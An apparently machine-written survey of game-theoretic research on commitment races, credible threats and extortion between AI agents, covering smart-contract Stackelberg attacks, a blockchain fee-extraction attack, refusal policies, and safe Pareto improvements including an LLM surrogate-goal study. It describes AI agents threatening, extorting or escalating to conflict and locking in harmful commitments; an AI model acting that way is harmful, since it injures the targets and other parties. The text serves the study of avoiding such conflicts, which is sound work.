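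Building up forces to make a threat credible can produce a war that both sides enter with full information. At first, neither knows how determined the other is, so each arms in the hope of making the other back down. Both can end up with enough forces to prefer fighting to conceding, but not enough to deter the other. In a game of chicken, suppose a collision initially gives each agent 0, and every unit an agent spends raises its own collision payoff by 0.6. After spending 2 units, it would get 1.2 from a collision, more than the 1 it gets by yielding. If both have spent 2, both stand firm, and each ends up with −0.8 after subtracting what it spent. AI agents could get into this position by spending on things that are useful mainly in a fight, such as preparation for a lawsuit.

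### Threats written into smart contracts

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies irrevocable commitments, such as smart contracts, that can depend on other players' commitments as well as their actions. In its simplest example, one player can give a coin to a second player, who can then trigger a nuclear annihilation that would kill both. A threat to do so is normally empty, so the first player keeps the coin. If the second player can deploy a contract that triggers annihilation unless they receive the coin, the first player hands it over.

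They call this a Stackelberg attack, after a model in which a leader commits before a follower responds. In a two-player game where each player sees the other's moves, the leader can force the follower to accept an outcome if the leader can also impose one that is worse for the follower. In the extortion example, the threatener can reduce the target's payoff to −4, so it could demand anything up to just below 4.

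A game is Stackelberg resilient if letting players make such commitments does not change its equilibrium payoffs, whatever order they commit in. A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favorite outcome. Chicken and the extortion game are not resilient. The prisoner's dilemma is not resilient either, but there commitment helps both players, because a player could commit to cooperating only with someone who has made a matching commitment.

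The design of a deposit contract can determine whether an attack is possible. Landis and Schwartzbach analyzed two escrow systems that hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, and found that only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute an item that actually arrived, and the buyer loses its deposit. Checking for resilience is quick when there are two players who can see each other's moves, but NP-hard with more than two. If a game is resilient when everyone can commit, it is also resilient when fewer can, so a designer does not have to check those cases separately.

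Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe an attack on digital currency markets. The operators who add blocks to a blockchain take turns, and a user who dislikes one operator's price can wait for the next. If waiting for one block costs the user 10% of the trade's value, the first operator can charge at most 10%. But if the first operator can threaten to undercut any later operator that does not commit to an even higher price, the others comply, and the first operator can take the whole value of the trade because the user has no cheaper option. Landis and Schwartzbach thought the programs most blockchains could run were too limited for this attack, but worried that later improvements might make it possible.

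### Are threats or promises easier to make credible?

Since 2020, some people who study conflict between AI systems have argued that these systems will find it easier to make credible promises than credible threats. Showing what a complex AI system will do takes work on both sides, such as inspecting its code or paying a neutral system to evaluate it. A partner that hopes for a profitable deal will help with this work, but the target of a threat has no reason to help. Human institutions also favor promises over threats. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Supporters of this view make an exception for simple automatic devices, which can carry out a destructive threat but are too crude for most trade.

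A deposit in a smart contract may be such a device. Anyone can read the contract, so the threatener needs no help from the target. Kokotajlo's point about changing code also suggests that AI systems will find it easy to make credible threats. A target could refuse to look, and DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether one agent can force another to verify its commitment. But refusing to look protects the target only if the threatener anticipates it, because a threatener that has already locked up its deposit will do the damage anyway.

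A contract can easily check whether a payment arrived, but to back a threat it also needs evidence that the threatener did the damage. Publishing a stolen file leaves public proof, while someone would have to judge whether a threat to ruin a company's reputation had been carried out. The marketplaces, arbitrators and courts that judge promises would refuse to enforce extortion, so promises have a clear advantage over threats when someone must judge whether a commitment was kept. That advantage mostly disappears for crude threats between strangers on a public ledger, where deposits could help extortionists as much as honest traders.

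### Refusing to pay

A target can use a deposit to defend itself. It loses 3 if it pays the extortionist and 4 if it refuses, so a deposit of more than 1, forfeited if it pays, makes refusal its best choice. An extortionist that sees this deposit in time can only lose by making the threat. However, the contract must be able to detect payments, and a target could pay secretly.

The defense also fails against threateners that have already committed, do not understand the policy or want to do damage for its own sake. Suppose threateners still make a fraction *x* of their threats after the target adopts a policy of refusal. For each threat it would otherwise have faced, the target loses 4*x* on average by refusing, compared with 3 by giving in, so refusal is worthwhile if it prevents more than a quarter of threats.

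A threatener that moves first can even threaten to punish its target for committing to refuse. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders whether to retaliate if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An enemy that could read the letter might commit to attacking if the letter ordered retaliation. The prime minister would then have to choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country undefended.

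Refusal is more dangerous in the game of chicken, where both sides have a claim to the same thing, because two agents that never yield always collide. An agent therefore needs to distinguish extortion from an ordinary dispute. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because they drew this distinction differently.

### Yielding some of the time

An agent can discourage unfair demands without always refusing them. Suppose a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The responder thinks 5 each is fair. If offered less, it accepts with a probability just low enough that the proposer cannot gain by asking for more than 5.

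| Proposer keeps | Highest chance of acceptance | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 5.5 | 91% | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 |

Small disagreements about what is fair waste little. If the proposer honestly believes that its fair share is 5.5, the two fail to agree in about one case in eleven, whereas they would always fail if the responder insisted on 5.

The same idea works in chicken if B can see A's commitment before choosing. B yields if A has committed to yield, and yields slightly less than 60% of the time if A has committed to stand firm. A then gets less than 0.6 × 5 = 3 by standing firm, so it prefers to yield, which gets it 3. If A stands firm anyway, B averages just under 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding.

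Against extortion, the policy is almost the same as always refusing. If the target pays with probability *y*, the threatener's expected payoff is 3*y* − (1 − *y*), which is negative only when *y* is below 1/4. The target would therefore have to refuse more than three-quarters of the time, and if it were threatened anyway, it would lose more than 3.75 on average.

The proposer also has to believe that the responder will refuse at random. Once the responder has received an unfair offer, it always gains by accepting, so it needs a commitment device, such as a program that draws a random number in public. The agents also have to decide what is fair. If they disagree widely, refusing some of the time can waste almost as much as always refusing. If an agent changes its idea of fairness whenever others reject its offers, they have a reason to reject more.

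### Commitments that depend on each other

An agent whose program can read its opponent's program doesn't have to choose between a rigid demand and surrender. But flexibility can lead opponents to demand more. If B's program lowers its demand whenever the two programs clash, A has a reason to write a program that demands more from any program that makes such concessions. B may then prefer a program that never adjusts its demand.

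Agents could reduce the damage by scaling the punishment to the size of the disagreement. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader considers two agents that each commit to taking 51% of a resource. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is much better than nothing.

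Agents lose much more when their demands overlap more. By the same rule, two agents that each demand 60% end up with 20%, and two that each demand two-thirds get nothing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that agents avoid races by not simulating each other until they had committed. A later author's note reports a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and defends the proposal only as a way to stop a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

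### Reducing the harm without changing the contest

Making collisions less harmful can leave agents worse off. If a collision in chicken gave each player 0.9 instead of 0, they would have less reason to avoid it. In the random equilibrium, each would stand firm about 95% of the time and average 1.10, down from 1.67.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem. It is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) achieve this by replacing the game with one that has the same strategic structure but better outcomes, without requiring the players to agree on who would have won.

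One proposed scheme uses an outside investor. In the game of chicken, each player secretly writes down "yield" or "stand firm", and a contract reveals both choices. The contract prevents a real collision whatever the players chose, so they always have 6 to share. It then uses payments to give each player exactly what the original game would have given. If both wrote "stand firm", each gets 0 and the investor receives all 6.

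The players sell this right to the investor before they choose. In the random equilibrium, both stand firm 4/9 of the time, so the right is worth 4/9 × 6, or about 2.67. Each player gets half of the price whatever happens next, which raises its average payoff from 1.67 to 3. Their incentives do not change, because a collision still gives them nothing beyond the price already received.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such a scheme can improve almost any game in which the players' total payoff varies, even if the price is low. But the players must not commit to a strategy before the sale, since they could raise the price by making collisions more likely. The investor must not be able to influence their play, and the price should stay hidden until they have chosen their strategies. The scheme also assumes that money can compensate for anything at stake.

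Burning resources can sometimes also make an improvement possible. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, an outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 nothing. The players could jointly reach an outcome worth 5 to each, but a higher payoff for player 2 would change its incentives. If player 2 burns its 5, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 is no worse off. The benefit is limited, because in a two-player game where a scheme without burning fails, burning can help only one of the players.

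Programs can also renegotiate after a clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give each program a step that replaces an inefficient outcome with one that is better for both players. To keep this from encouraging tougher demands, a program can renegotiate only with opponents that would have made the same demand even without renegotiation.

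Extortion requires a different version, called a surrogate goal. The target's principal tells its agent to care as much about the threatener burning money as about the threatener doing damage. The threatener can then threaten to burn 1 unit of money instead of spending it on damage.

| After the target refuses | Threatener's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener spends 1 on damage | −1 | −4 |
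| The threatener burns 1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent gives in as often as before, so the threatener loses nothing by switching to the harmless threat. If the agent gives in half the time, the principal's average loss from a threat falls from 3.5 to 1.5. The principal still loses 3 whenever the agent pays, so a surrogate goal does not prevent extortion. The surrogate goal also has to be credible, because the principal would gain by secretly telling the agent to ignore burnt money, and a threatener that suspected this would go back to threatening damage.

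Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether models gave in equally often to both. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

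Explaining in a prompt that the model should respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well. One was to train the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The other used three separate prompts, which had the model detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Using separate prompts had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to give in to pointless ones.

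Agents may also fail to adopt an improvement that would help them all, because there are often several to choose from and each side may hold out for its favorite. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in randomly generated games that payments between players made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make choosing between them harder. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule such improvements out. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), he describes early plans to test language models for this kind of behavior.
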